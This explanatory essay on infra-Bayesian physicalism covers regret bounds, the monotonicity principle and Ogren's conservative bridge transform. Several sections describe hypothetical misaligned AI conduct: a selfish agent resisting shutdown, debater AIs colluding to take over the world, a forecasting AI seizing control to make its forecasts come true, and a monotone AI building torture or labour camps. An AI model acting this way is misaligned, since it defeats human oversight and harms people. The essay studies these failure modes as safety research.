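*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of decisions. The paper's agent makes predictions by running an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market when the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's set. The bettor for a true hypothesis reliably profits, but the total wealth in the market is fixed, so the predictions can't stay far outside the true hypothesis's set for long.

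This doesn't prevent the market from overestimating rewards. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, and the arm actually pays 0.8. A market that always predicts 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but it will mislead the agent. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the market's prediction is too high.

One of their results bounds the regret of an agent that plays an H-step game T times. The game has S states and A actions, and nature chooses each transition from a set of distributions. The regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret of order √T.

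*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a narrower problem. The arms are the points of one ball and the outcomes are the points of another. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The agent summarizes what it has learned as an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. It plays the most promising arm until the average outcome strays too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. It does this only about log *T* times. Its regret grows as √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), and they credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with the improvement to √*T*.

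Several small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means it has no efficient algorithm unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. In most of Kosoy and Pathak's examples, choosing the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known, but they also give one where that choice is easy and learning is still hard.

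*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that implemented infra-Bayesian agents do better in the worst case than classical reinforcement-learning agents. This is expected because infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case, so the result is mainly a check that the idea works in practice.

In all three theoretical papers, the agent is Cartesian, and its reward is a known function of what it does and what it then observes. Ann could use the theorems to work out how quickly she could learn which clinic sends better reports, but they don't cover the case where she wants to know which clinic keeps Ben healthier and the reports may be false. The theorems' bounds therefore don't automatically apply to an agent that defines its rewards on the hidden states of an ontological model.

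### What a physicalist agent could learn

There were no regret bounds for physicalist agents in April 2025, when *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* called the missing connection to learning theory the theory's biggest gap. The 2025 and 2026 results for cartesian agents don't fill that gap. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel suggested without proof that low regret should be possible if an experiment can reveal the true hypothesis while sacrificing little utility.

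Kosoy has since proposed defining physicalist learning as learning about computable mathematics. Her reason is that the physical world contains traps, so she thinks an agent can't, in general, learn the truth about it. If Ann gives Ben a drug to find out whether it is fatal, she can't undo the result. But an agent can run a program as many times as it likes without doing harm, if we ignore side effects.

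The agent starts with hypotheses about the outputs of programs and a prior over what the physical world is like given those outputs. It has three parts: a Learner, a Simulator and a Controller. During training, the Learner chooses programs for the Simulator to run and analyzes the results. The Learner then writes a program for the Controller, which interacts with the outside world. The agent's regret should shrink to zero as its computing time grows.

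Suppose Ann thinks Ben has one form of an illness with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. She can't work out in her head how each form would respond to two available drugs, so she runs simulations. In the simulations, the first drug always cures the first form and never cures the second, while the second drug cures either form with probability 0.7. She should therefore choose the second drug, since the first has only a 0.6 probability of curing Ben.

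If Ben has the first form, Ann has missed a certain cure. She still has no regret by Kosoy's definition, because it compares her with an agent that knows all the relevant mathematics but has the same prior about the world. The Controller's program can include instructions for responding to test results, so the agent may still find out which form Ben has, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will. The definition is therefore a much weaker standard than the one in the bandit theorems, which compare the agent with one that knows the true hypothesis about its environment.

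Ignoring the side effects of computation is also awkward for a physicalist. If the Simulator runs a complete simulation of Ben dying in pain, that computation has run in the world, and an agent that cares about Ben should count it as real. Kosoy ignores these effects because an agent that had to avoid them couldn't experiment freely.

The definition allows the Learner to choose its simulations at random. Otherwise, an agent that plans for the worst would have to consider that mathematics might behave differently on exactly the cases the agent was going to check. But if the world contains enough copies of the agent, one of them will make even a very unlikely series of random choices. Kosoy therefore adjusts the definition to allow small differences in probability. She hasn't published a proof that any agent satisfies the definition.

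### Preferences without a utility function over worlds

Both of Kosoy's accounts assume that an agent's preferences form a utility function over descriptions of the world. Abram Demski has argued for dropping this assumption. He objects to defining the function over complete states of the universe in the language of our best physics, because this leads to ontological crises. He also objects to requiring the function to be computable.

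He proposes to use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework instead, which assigns a probability *P* and a desirability *D* directly to propositions such as "Ben is well". There need not be any complete worlds underneath. The main rule is that if two propositions *A* and *B* can't both be true, then

D(A or B) = [P(A)·D(A) + P(B)·D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose Ann gives "Ben is well" a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 1. She then learns that some healthy people carry the disease, and gives "well and a carrier" and "well and not a carrier" a probability of 0.3 each. If she gives the first a desirability of 0.8, she must give the second 1.2 to keep the average at 1. Ann has made her preferences more detailed without assigning a value to any arrangement of particles.

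Kosoy agrees that the problem of ontology is real, but thinks this framework offers at most a hint of a solution. In the example, the rule doesn't determine whether Ann should value "well and a carrier" at 0.8 or 0.9. A full theory would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities change with evidence, and it would need a proof that agents following it do well. Kosoy believes Demski hopes to get this from logical induction, a theory of how to assign steadily improving probabilities to mathematical statements, but she doesn't think he has shown that it works. She also considers the change unnecessary, since an agent whose utility function applies to people and paperclips can keep that function when it learns about particles.

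The dispute about computability centres on an example in which an agent's utility is 1 if someone ever presses a button and 0 if no one does. No program can compute this utility from the history so far, because if no one has pressed the button yet, someone still might. Demski points out that the agent may still be able to compute the probability of a press, which is all it needs to make decisions.

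Kosoy replies with a counterexample in which someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button at step *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. The agent can compute the probability of any finite sequence of events, since it only has to run programs for a limited time. But no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, because this is the probability that a random program halts (Chaitin's constant). Kosoy adds that with utility functions like this, there may be no best policy. Demski would accept a limit on how badly the agent does, and he wants to allow for such preferences because people might have them.

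Demski also worries that a loose ontological model would make an agent timid. If people's intuitive physics didn't constrain microscopic events at all, and they prepared for the worst, they might expect any unusual experiment to destroy the world. Kosoy answers that the agent isn't completely ignorant about microscopic events, because its prior contains many hypotheses that are more detailed. This seems right as long as the prior gives the sensible hypotheses most of the weight.

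Demski and Kosoy disagree most about people who think in several ontologies at once. Demski gives the example of trying to reconcile a classical economist's values with a hippie's. In his view, this takes philosophical work that may never be finished, and mixing the two models can't replace that work. Kosoy doesn't think the mathematics of rational agents should be expected to reconcile such values. Her theory is about the preferences an ideal agent can have. Since people are only partly coherent, she would model their preferences as changing over time and leave an AI to learn how they change.

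Kosoy is right that Demski's proposal is unfinished, since it restricts how Ann may revise her values but doesn't include a method for revising them. But Kosoy's own answer also leaves a problem unsolved. Only some changes in a person's preferences are improvements by that person's own standards, and a record of how preferences change doesn't show which ones.

### Variables that different ontologies must share

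Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, has worked with David Lorell on when two agents with different models must share some concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents that make the same predictions about everything they can observe but explain it with different latent variables. They ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

Suppose two laboratories each test Ben's blood many times, and Ann explains the results by one variable, his blood type. Either laboratory's results are enough to determine the blood type, and once that is known, one laboratory's errors carry no information about the other's. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

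A doctor explains the same results in terms of the molecules on Ben's red blood cells. Her variable also accounts for everything the two sets of results have in common, so once its value is fixed, the two sets are independent. Each set still determines the blood type. If the blood type could still vary, the first set would carry information about the second, and they wouldn't be independent. The doctor's variable must therefore determine the blood type, so Ann can be sure that her concept has a counterpart in the doctor's model, even if she knows nothing about molecules.

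Real tests meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that the conclusion then holds approximately. They also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation. These results make precise Wentworth's earlier suggestion that an alien could discover the concept of a tree.

The theorem doesn't cover every change of ontology, because it assumes that the agents make the same predictions. People usually give up classical physics for quantum mechanics because the predictions differ. The theorem also doesn't cover variables that leave too little evidence. If the clinic may be taking bribes, Ann can't determine Ben's health from any batch of letters, so his health isn't a natural latent of the letters, although it might be one for a doctor who can examine him. Ghosts aren't natural latents either. Many people also value things such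 as loyalty or a fair trial, and no one has checked whether these meet the theorem's conditions.

Where the conditions hold, they could help answer the objection to ι. The agent could work out part of the map from the patterns that each hypothesis predicts, so the map would no longer be an arbitrary addition to the hypothesis.

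## Why did the original theory rule out outcomes worse than nothing?

Ann thinks some things that could happen to Ben are worse than his death. With an ontological model, she can express this by giving the state "in agony" a lower reward than the state "dead". As a physicalist agent, she can write a loss function with the same preference, but under the original theory she will act as if she didn't have that preference.

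Suppose Ann discovers that a server is running a detailed simulation of Ben in pain, and she can switch it off. If she does, something else might still be running the simulation. The original bridge transform never lets her rule this out, because of its downward closure. Her uncertainty is Knightian, meaning she has no probability for it, so she assumes the worst and acts as if the simulation is still running somewhere. Since the number of copies doesn't matter, she concludes that switching off the server would achieve nothing.

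But if she wants a program to run and is unsure whether it already is, the worst case is that nothing is running it, and she can rule that out by running it herself. So she has a reason to start good computations but no reason to stop bad ones.

The *monotonicity principle* requires loss functions to be *monotone*, which means that if the outputs of all the programs stay the same, the loss never rises when the world runs more of them. Kosoy told Filan that the principle is the strangest and most disputed part of the framework, and that she and Appel had many speculations about it but no good understanding. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the principle the biggest limitation of the original theory and removes it.

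### The nearest monotone loss

Kosoy and Appel could have let agents have any loss function they liked, but it would have made no difference to what the agents did. For any loss function *f*, define

f_max(*y*, α) = max f(*y*, β), where β runs over the subsets of α that contain *y*.

The world runs more computations when α is smaller, so f_max gives each outcome the highest loss among that outcome and all outcomes in which the world runs more. This makes f_max monotone for any *f*, because the maximum covers fewer outcomes when more computations are running. If *f* is already monotone, f_max equals *f*.

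Now let *B* be a set of contributions with downward closure, and write *B*(*f*) for the highest expected value of *f* under any member of *B*. Kosoy and Appel prove that

*B*(*f*) = *B*(f_max).

Since f_max is never lower than *f*, *B*(f_max) can't be lower than *B*(*f*). To show that it can't be higher either, we can start with the contribution in *B* that gives f_max its highest expected value, and move its weight on each outcome to the outcome with the highest *f* among those that run at least as much. Downward closure guarantees that the altered contribution is also in *B*. Its expected value of *f* equals the original's expected value of f_max, so *B*(*f*) is at least as high as *B*(f_max).

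An agent that uses *f* to judge the worst case in such a set therefore gets the same answer as one that uses f_max. Any part of *f* that makes it worse to run more computations has no effect on the result.

### The red room and the green room

Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one room to the other. All that matters is whether the world runs the agent's program on "red room", on "green room", on both or on neither. When and where the agent sees a room makes no difference.

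The principle requires the loss for "neither" to be at least as high as the loss for either room alone, and each of those to be at least as high as the loss for "both". The agent may still like one room much more than the other. The reader wondered whether the principle sets a baseline, with the agent's values added on top. Kosoy answered that it is only an inequality that the finished loss function has to satisfy.

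Suppose that the red room is pleasant and the green room is a torture chamber. A person in the agent's position might have the losses in the column headed *f*:

| The world runs the agent in | *f* | f_max |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0.5 | 1 |
| The red room only | 0 | 0.6 |
| The green room only | 1 | 1 |
| Both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The loss for the red room alone rises from 0 to 0.6, because an agent that knows it is in the red room can't rule out that it is also in the green one. The loss for neither room rises from 0.5 to 1, because if the agent doesn't know of anything running, the worst possibility is that only the torture is running.

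Under *f*, adding the torture chamber to the red room makes things worse by 0.6, and torture alone is worse than nothing by 0.5. Both differences disappear in f_max. This agent would add the torture chamber in exchange for a tiny reward. It would still choose the red room over the green one if it could have only one, and would still work to bring the red room about.

The selfish loss function in the 2021 paper, which takes the loss of the best-off copy, leads to the same behaviour as f_max. If the red room has a loss of 0, the green room has a loss of 1, and an agent in neither room gets the worst case, the four losses are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting 0.6 from the values of f_max and dividing by 0.4 gives the same numbers, so the two agents will make the same choices as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The f_max agent dislikes the torture but thinks it can't prevent it, while the selfish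 agent doesn't care about the torture once a better-off copy exists.

### Death, copies and opposed interests

Under a monotone loss function, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of everything the agent cares about, and creating another world with no causal connection to ours can never be bad on balance, whatever happens to the people in it.

For a selfish agent, nothing later in its life can be worse than dying now. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. Adding a copy of the agent also never makes things worse, even if the copy spends its whole life in the green room.

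The principle is more attractive when the agent learns about the world. Suppose Ann's physics improves, and she discovers that a process she had thought was simple is running simulations of people in pain. This would be terrible news to someone with ordinary human values. A physicalist Ann would have already assumed it, so it wouldn't raise her loss. If the more detailed physics includes computations she wants, her loss falls. Kosoy told Filan that the agent keeps looking for more detailed versions of its hypotheses to test because it can use them to reduce its loss.

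Two physicalist agents also can't have strictly opposed interests. In a zero-sum conflict, one agent's loss is the other's gain, so if one agent's loss function is *L*, the other's is −*L*. If *L* is monotone, running nothing is at least as bad for the first agent as running the red room. If −*L* is monotone too, the same is true for the second agent, so *L* must be equal for the two outcomes. The same argument applies to every other outcome, since each runs at least as much as nothing does. *L* is therefore constant, except that it may still depend on mathematical facts that neither agent can change.

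Kosoy applies this result to *debate*, a proposed method for making AI systems safer, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question and a person decides who has won. The method relies on each AI wanting the other to lose. If both are selfish physicalist agents, they could instead take over the world together and run each debater's program on the input "I won the debate", which would satisfy both. Neither would mind if its program also ran on "I lost", because a bad experience in one place doesn't reduce the value of a good one in another.

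Kosoy gives a similar example of an AI trained to make forecasts or to imitate a person. Such an AI could take over the world and run itself on inputs in which all its forecasts come true. In 2021, she and Appel had suggested that the monotonicity principle might cause less trouble for methods based on imitation, since the AI wouldn't need to learn anyone's loss function. Her later example suggests that these methods become more dangerous if the AI is a physicalist agent. An AI that has learned what its user wants at least has a reason to care about the world outside its own experiences.

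### Is physicalism to blame?

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent several months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy, argues that the problem is wider than physicalism. He thinks it affects any infra-Bayesian agent that holds a fairly common moral view: the badness of torturing identical copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than the number of copies. Someone might hold that torturing two copies is no worse than torturing one, or that the badness grows with the square root of the number. Matolcsi holds a view of this kind himself and says most people he asked agreed with it.

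In his example, an agent can create a new person and torture him for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about everything it has no information about, such as what is inside quarks. It therefore assumes that quarks are full of tiny copies of this person suffering in the same way, so adding one more makes things almost no worse. Because ice creams are good, the worst case is that quarks contain none, so the child's ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the offer.

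To put numbers on this, suppose the torture of one person has a badness of 1,000,000, the ice cream is worth 1, and badness grows with the square root of the number of copies. There has to be some limit on the number of hidden copies, or the worst case would be infinitely bad whatever the agent did, so let the limit be a trillion. The agent assumes that all of them exist. One more raises the total badness by

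1,000,000 × (√(10^12 + 1) − √(10^12)) ≈ 0.5,

which is less than the value of the ice cream.

A Bayesian with the same moral view might also believe that the universe is full of hidden copies, but she would have no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams. If there were a trillion of each, and the value of ice creams also grew with the square root of their number, one more ice cream would be worth only about 0.0000005. The torture would still be a million times as important as the ice cream, so she would refuse.

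If badness is simply proportional to the number of copies, the argument fails, because one more tortured person adds the full 1,000,000 however many there are already. Matolcsi accepts that this would fix the problem for infra-Bayesian agents in general. Physicalist agents can't use this fix without major changes to the theory, because the number of copies has no meaning for them. He also thinks the need for such a fix is evidence of a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism.

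Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if, under the agent's Knightian uncertainty, anything could be simulated anywhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes this assumption to obtain its theorems about more detailed descriptions of the world. She conjectures that these theorems matter for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary. Other infra-Bayesian agents don't need this assumption.

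The arithmetic supports her, because an infra-Bayesian agent averages across its hypotheses. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.001 to a hypothesis with no hidden copies, and the rest to the one that allows a trillion. The torture now adds 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 0.5, or about 1,000, and the agent refuses. It would accept only if the first hypothesis had less than about one two-millionth of the weight. With the original bridge transform, however, every hypothesis allows the hidden copies, so no choice of prior would make the agent refuse.

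Matolcsi still has a point about ordinary infra-Bayesian agents. A hypothesis that excludes hidden torture has to include a definite claim about places the agent will never see, and no evidence will ever confirm that claim. The agent will refuse only if someone has put such a hypothesis into its prior.

One reader of Matolcsi's argument blamed the theory's pessimism for the problem. He argued that assuming the worst is sensible in most everyday situations because people have already arranged things well, so a random change to a human body or a city will almost always do damage. But some situations are worse than random. If meteorites fell on an old minefield, they would set off some mines and leave it safer. The reader suggested that an agent should expect the unknown to push things towards the state that random disturbance would produce, which may be better or worse than the present one.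 He said he had no idea how this change would affect the theory's proofs.

### How harmful would a monotone AI be?

Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle the most objectionable feature of physicalism, but they argue that an AI obeying it would probably still do nearly what its user wanted. They imagine a user whose loss function depends on the complete history of a cellular automaton, which stands in for the world. The user may have ordinary human values, under which some histories are worse than nothing. The AI learns this loss function and then applies the paper's method, which evaluates the world by the best history it computes.

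When the AI is choosing between possible futures for a single world, it ranks complete histories just as the user does. Kosoy and Appel see two situations in which it might choose wrongly. First, it might have to choose between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse. They argue that if these are the only options left, something must already have gone terribly wrong. Second, it might create several disconnected worlds, some good and some horrible, and take account only of the best. They think it would usually have no incentive to do this.

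Kosoy and Appel do describe one case where it would. If the AI is looking for a compromise between several users, it might give each of them a separate world. This could be much worse than the AI believes, because one user's world might contain things that another user considers atrocities. They add that the question needs more careful analysis, and that they could easily have overlooked other ways for things to go wrong.

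In discussions with Matolcsi, Kosoy also argued that a monotone AI would have little reason to create suffering, because it can still prefer happiness. The part of the universe an AI can reach is probably finite, so any region it fills with suffering is a region it can't fill with happiness.

Matolcsi strongly rejects this reasoning. The argument from opportunity cost assumes that suffering and happiness compete for the same resources, but suffering can also be a means of producing happiness. His example is an AI that forces everyone on Earth into labour camps to build space probes faster. The probes would then reach a slightly larger part of the universe, which the AI could fill with happy computations billions of years from now.

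In the two-room example, a small gain would be enough for the AI to build the torture chamber. Suppose the AI has a 0.7 chance of bringing about the red room, and otherwise neither room exists. It can raise that chance to 0.71 by running the torture chamber for certain. Under *f*, this is much worse, because the expected loss rises from 0.15 to 0.716. Under f_max, the expected loss falls from 0.72 to 0.716, so the AI builds the torture chamber.

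Matolcsi also doubts that the AI would always have something better to simulate than suffering. A physicalist agent gains nothing by repeating an experience, so once the AI had simulated most ordinary pleasures, it would have to look for new ones. It might then simulate the joy of rescuing someone from a torture chamber, or a sadist's pleasure in torturing people. The victim's part of the computation wouldn't lower its utility. He considers treating the whole episode as a single computation with no value, but he doesn't believe anyone could anticipate every such case. He would rather have an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips than one that couldn't regard anything as worse than nonexistence.

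Kosoy answered that she regards the theory as a direction for research, not a proposal to build a powerful AI on the first philosophical assumptions that occurred to her. She says that nobody is close to being confident enough in the theory's assumptions to build such an AI.

The labour camps are a stronger objection to some monotone loss functions than to others. They are a problem if the AI values each happy life as a separate computation, because the prisoners' lives then don't affect the loss. In Kosoy and Appel's example, the AI evaluates the history of the world as a whole. It assigns a history with labour camps the same loss the user would, so it would build the camps only if the user thought the probes were worth it.

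But, as with diamonds, a complete simulation of a world better than ours would determine the loss by itself. The AI could then force people into labour camps to build the computer for the simulation, and the history it used to judge the result would not include the camps. This is a case of Kosoy and Appel's second exception, with one good world and one horrible one. The AI would have an incentive to create this situation whenever simulating a nearly perfect world was easier than improving the one its user lives in.

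## Can the theory allow outcomes worse than nothing, and what is lost?

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel knew of a simple way to avoid the monotonicity principle, which was to keep only the parts of the bridge transform that run as few computations as possible. They didn't adopt it because it breaks the theorems about more detailed descriptions of the world, and they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way. A year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of meant accepting something philosophically strange. She later sketched a version of the 2021 method in a short post, with a new definition of a hypothesis. Marcus Ogren published the full account, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, in April 2025, and credits Kosoy with all the mathematics.

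### Computationalist hypotheses

The new version begins with beliefs about the pairs (*y*, α) of program outputs and manifest facts. A *computationalist hypothesis* is a set Λ of contributions on these pairs. Like Θ, it is closed and convex and contains every contribution smaller than one it already has. It must also meet two conditions:

1. Λ gives weight only to pairs in which *y* belongs to α.
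2. Take any contribution in Λ and any function *s* from Γ to Γ. Replace *y* with *s*(*y*) in every pair, leave α alone, and delete the pairs in which *s*(*y*) is not in α. The result must belong to Λ.

In symbols, the second condition is

χ_{elΓ} (*s* × id)_* Λ ⊆ Λ for every *s*: Γ → Γ.

It means an agent can be sure of a program's result only if it also believes the world runs the program. Suppose α contains one universe in which 7×9 is 63 and another in which it is 64, so nothing in the world depends on the product. If Λ allows this α when the product is 63, it must also allow it when the product is 64. Even if Λ contains the belief that the two are equally likely, it must also contain the belief that the product is certainly 64, because an *s* that changes 63 to 64 puts all the weight on 64. But if α contains only the universe with 63, the same change deletes everything, and Λ doesn't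 have to contain anything new.

The condition also means that running one program can require running at least part of another. Suppose Ann believes that a server will simulate Ben in pain only if a long calculation gives an even number. If the world ran the simulation without doing any of the calculation, α would contain some universes where the result is even and others where it is odd. Changing the result from even to odd would leave α as it was, so the simulation would still be running, which Ann's hypothesis rules out. The world must therefore do enough of the calculation to settle whether the result is even. If the calculation has only two possible results, the world must run it in full.

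Ogren proves that mixing computationalist hypotheses with prior weights produces another computationalist hypothesis. Taking the contributions that several of them have in common does too, though this second property fails for the hypotheses of the original theory. He counts these results as weak evidence that the concept is natural, which seems about right, since many useless definitions also behave well under mixing.

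### The conservative bridge transform

Ann's theories of physics still describe programs and physical states, so she needs a way to turn them into computationalist hypotheses. The original bridge transform does this, but every hypothesis it produces includes the possibility that the world runs everything. Ogren calls it the liberal bridge transform. The conservative bridge transform of a belief Θ, written CBr(Θ), takes four steps:

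1. Find Br(Θ), the set of all contributions on triples (*y*, α, *x*) that pass the original test.
2. Keep only the maximal ones. A contribution is maximal if nobody can move any of its weight to a larger α, or add weight to it, without leaving Br(Θ).
3. For every contribution that remains and every function *s*, replace *y* with *s*(*y*), delete the triples in which *s*(*y*) is not in α, and add the result to the collection.
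4. Add all weighted averages of the members, the limits of these averages, and every contribution with smaller weights.

A larger α means the world runs fewer computations, so the second step discards every contribution that runs more than necessary. The third step makes the collection satisfy the second condition on computationalist hypotheses, and the fourth makes it closed and convex.

In the example of the lamp that lights up red or green, the original transform allowed any probability from 0.3 to 1 that the program is running when its output is 0. Only one of the contributions in which the output is certainly 0 is maximal, and it puts 0.7 of the weight on {0, 1}, where the program isn't running, and 0.3 on {0}, where it is. The second step therefore discards the contribution in which the program is certain to be running. If *s* then changes the output from 0 to 1, the third step moves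 the 0.7 to output 1 and deletes the 0.3.

If the lamp is green whatever the program outputs, and the agent is completely ignorant of the output, every maximal contribution puts all its weight on {0, 1}, so the agent is certain that the program isn't running. Kosoy describes the new transform as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the agent's beliefs contain a reason why it must. Most people reason the same way about a chair. Nothing they believe about it depends on the output of a simulation of someone suffering, so they conclude that it isn't running one.

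Ogren proves three things about the transform. The first is that its result is always a computationalist hypothesis once the physical states are dropped. The main step in the proof is to check that changing outputs twice produces nothing new. This holds because two changes in a row never leave more weight than a single change that combines them, and the fourth step has already added every contribution with smaller weights.

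He also proves that applying the transform a second time changes nothing. In the second application, the agent uses the sets α from the first as its physical states. The transform can't produce a set larger than α, because a larger set would contain a universe that the physical state excludes. Since the transform keeps only the largest possible sets, the result is α again.

The third result follows from this. The transform can produce any computationalist hypothesis, because an agent can start with that hypothesis, treat its sets α as physical states, and get the same hypothesis back. These hypotheses include ones on which the world definitely doesn't run a particular program.

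### Loss functions without the restriction

Under the original theory, even if Ann's loss function *f* penalized suffering, she would still act on f_max, because Br(Θ) always allowed weight to move to outcomes with more computations. CBr(Θ) doesn't allow this, so she acts on *f* itself, which can be any function on elΓ.

Suppose a server will simulate the next hour of Ben's pain unless Ann switches it off. Her loss is 1 if the world runs that hour and 0 if it doesn't. With the original transform, she has no reason to switch the server off. With the conservative transform, her loss is 0 if she switches it off and has no reason to think that anything else is running the same hour. She still can't undo the hours that have already run, because α covers the whole history of the world. If a second server will run the same hour anyway, switching off the first doesn't reduce her loss, because the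 theory still doesn't count identical copies.

The agent with the red and green rooms now also acts on *f*, so it no longer runs the torture chamber to make the red room slightly more likely.

A physicalist agent can now refuse Matolcsi's offer of an ice cream in return for torture, as other infra-Bayesian agents already could. To do so, it only needs to give a small weight, such as 0.001, to a hypothesis in which nothing else runs the same computation.

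A selfish agent also no longer has to ignore its worse-off copies. When one copy had two hot baths and another had two cold ones, the selfish loss function in the 2021 paper gave 0. The agent can now use the average loss, 1, or the worse-off copy's loss, 2. It can also regard some lives as worse than death. Two agents can now have strictly opposed interests, because 1 − *L* is allowed whenever *L* is an allowed loss function with values between 0 and 1. Two AIs in a debate could therefore each want the other to lose, as debate requires.

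An agent that penalizes suffering also has reason to be careful about what it simulates while thinking. Ogren suggests that it could use rough estimates to narrow down the result of a painful computation without running it in full. He adds that too much of this caution might prevent the agent from learning, and that the agent may need to be allowed to disregard whatever runs on one trusted computer. That exemption would permit the harm the loss function was meant to prevent, provided it happened on that computer.

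### What happens when a belief becomes more precise

With the original transform, if an agent narrows its beliefs about programs and physics, its beliefs about which programs are running also become narrower, or stay the same. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample for the new transform in a footnote. There is only one physical state, and Γ = {1, 2}, which we can read as the two possible outputs of a single program. The agent starts out completely ignorant of the output and then becomes certain that it is 1. The transforms allow these pairs (*y*, α):

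| Belief about the output | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| No idea | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Certainly 1 | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

In the second row, α can't be {1, 2}, because changing the output to 2 would contradict what the agent believes, so the program must be running. In the first row, the original transform already allowed this possibility, but the conservative transform excluded it. Narrowing the belief therefore adds a possibility under the conservative transform.

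If the loss is 1 when the program runs and 0 when it doesn't, the agent's worst case goes from 0 to 1. This is less strange if the agent learned the output by running the program, because the program has then actually run. But the example has only one physical state, so the change comes entirely from what the agent assumes.

Describing the physics in more detail causes the same problem. If Ann describes the computer screen only as on or off, the conservative transform implies that the program behind the digits isn't running. Once she includes the digits, it implies that the program is running. Everything in her first description was true, but she drew a false conclusion from what it left out.

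I think the most serious drawback of the repair is that it weakens a guarantee of infra-Bayesianism. Under the original guarantee, an agent's expected loss would be no higher than it had calculated, as long as the truth lay within its set. Ann's coarse hypothesis is correct about the screen, and if she wants to avoid the program, the original transform gives her a worst-case loss of 1. The conservative transform gives her 0, but her actual loss is 1. The guarantee now holds only if her hypothesis is also right about which programs run.

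The problem is worst when the agent knows least, that is, when it considers every combination of program outputs and physical states possible. Such an agent doesn't know whether the world depends on any program. The original transform leaves all the possibilities open, while the conservative one makes the agent certain that the world doesn't depend on any program.

Ann can avoid this with a hypothesis that explicitly leaves open whether the program is running. Ogren's third theorem guarantees that the conservative transform can produce such a hypothesis. However, she has to think of the possibility and include it in her physics, whereas the original transform would have included it for her.

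### Does learning need the lost property?

Nobody has proved that learning requires the property. Kosoy and Appel warned in 2021 that they expected it to, but *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* doesn't prove that learning can do without it either. No regret bound exists for physicalist agents with or without the property, so we can't yet compare how well the two kinds learn.

Kosoy does think the monotonicity principle contained a truth about learning that still holds after the repair. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't learn with confidence that a program isn't. If Ann sees the output on a screen, she knows that something computed it. If she searches every server she can find and sees no simulation of Ben, one may still be running in a place she will never reach. The hypotheses with and without a hidden server predict the same observations, so evidence can't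 distinguish them. An agent therefore can't be guaranteed to do nearly as well under both hypotheses as it would if it knew which one was true.

The two transforms treat this ignorance differently. With the original, an agent that fears the simulation behaves as if it were running, while with the conservative one it behaves as if it weren't, unless its hypothesis contains a reason to think otherwise. The conservative transform still rests on an assumption, but it produces much more sensible behaviour in a creature with human fears.

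Kosoy no longer seems to prefer the monotone version. Her sketch of the repair described the new framework as more natural in other respects too, and her later definition of physicalist learning builds on it. In that definition, the agent has a prior over α for each computational universe *y*. If, given *y*, the agent allows some weight on sets α that also contain another universe *y*′, it must allow the same weight on those sets given *y*′. This is the second condition on computationalist hypotheses in a different form. The loss can be any function of α with values between 0 and 1, and it may also depend on how long the agent has been training. It doesn't have to fall when more computations run.

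Kosoy has also outlined a prior that needs neither physical states nor a bridge transform. Each hypothesis is a machine that can look up the outputs of programs in two computational universes, *y* and *y*′, and decides whether *y*′ belongs to α. It can exclude *y*′ only if it has looked up a program whose output differs between the two, so a machine that never looks up the simulation of Ben can't make that simulation run. The machine can also read bits whose values are left entirely uncertain, and a hypothesis can use one to leave open whether the world runs the simulation. Kosoy hasn't shown that an agent with such a prior would learn.

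Several of the older theorems about quantum mechanics also need new proofs because they rely on the monotonicity principle. Ogren lists reworking them for the new version as a possible project.

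## Do people value only what gets computed?

With the conservative bridge transform, Ann can count Ben's agony as worse than his death, but her loss still depends only on what programs output and on which of them the world runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the underlying view *computationalist metaphysics*, on which something exists if the universe carries out a particular computation, no matter where or how. People often do care where and how, since they want their friend rather than a simulation of him, and they want him well this year rather than in a million years.

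### A theory of people

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel argue that the theory fits human values. They think human preferences are not very different from a preference for diamonds. Most of what we value involves people and how they treat one another, and each of us has a "theory of people" implicit in our brain. One could write a loss function in terms of that theory, just as the designer of a diamond maximizer would write one in terms of classical physics.

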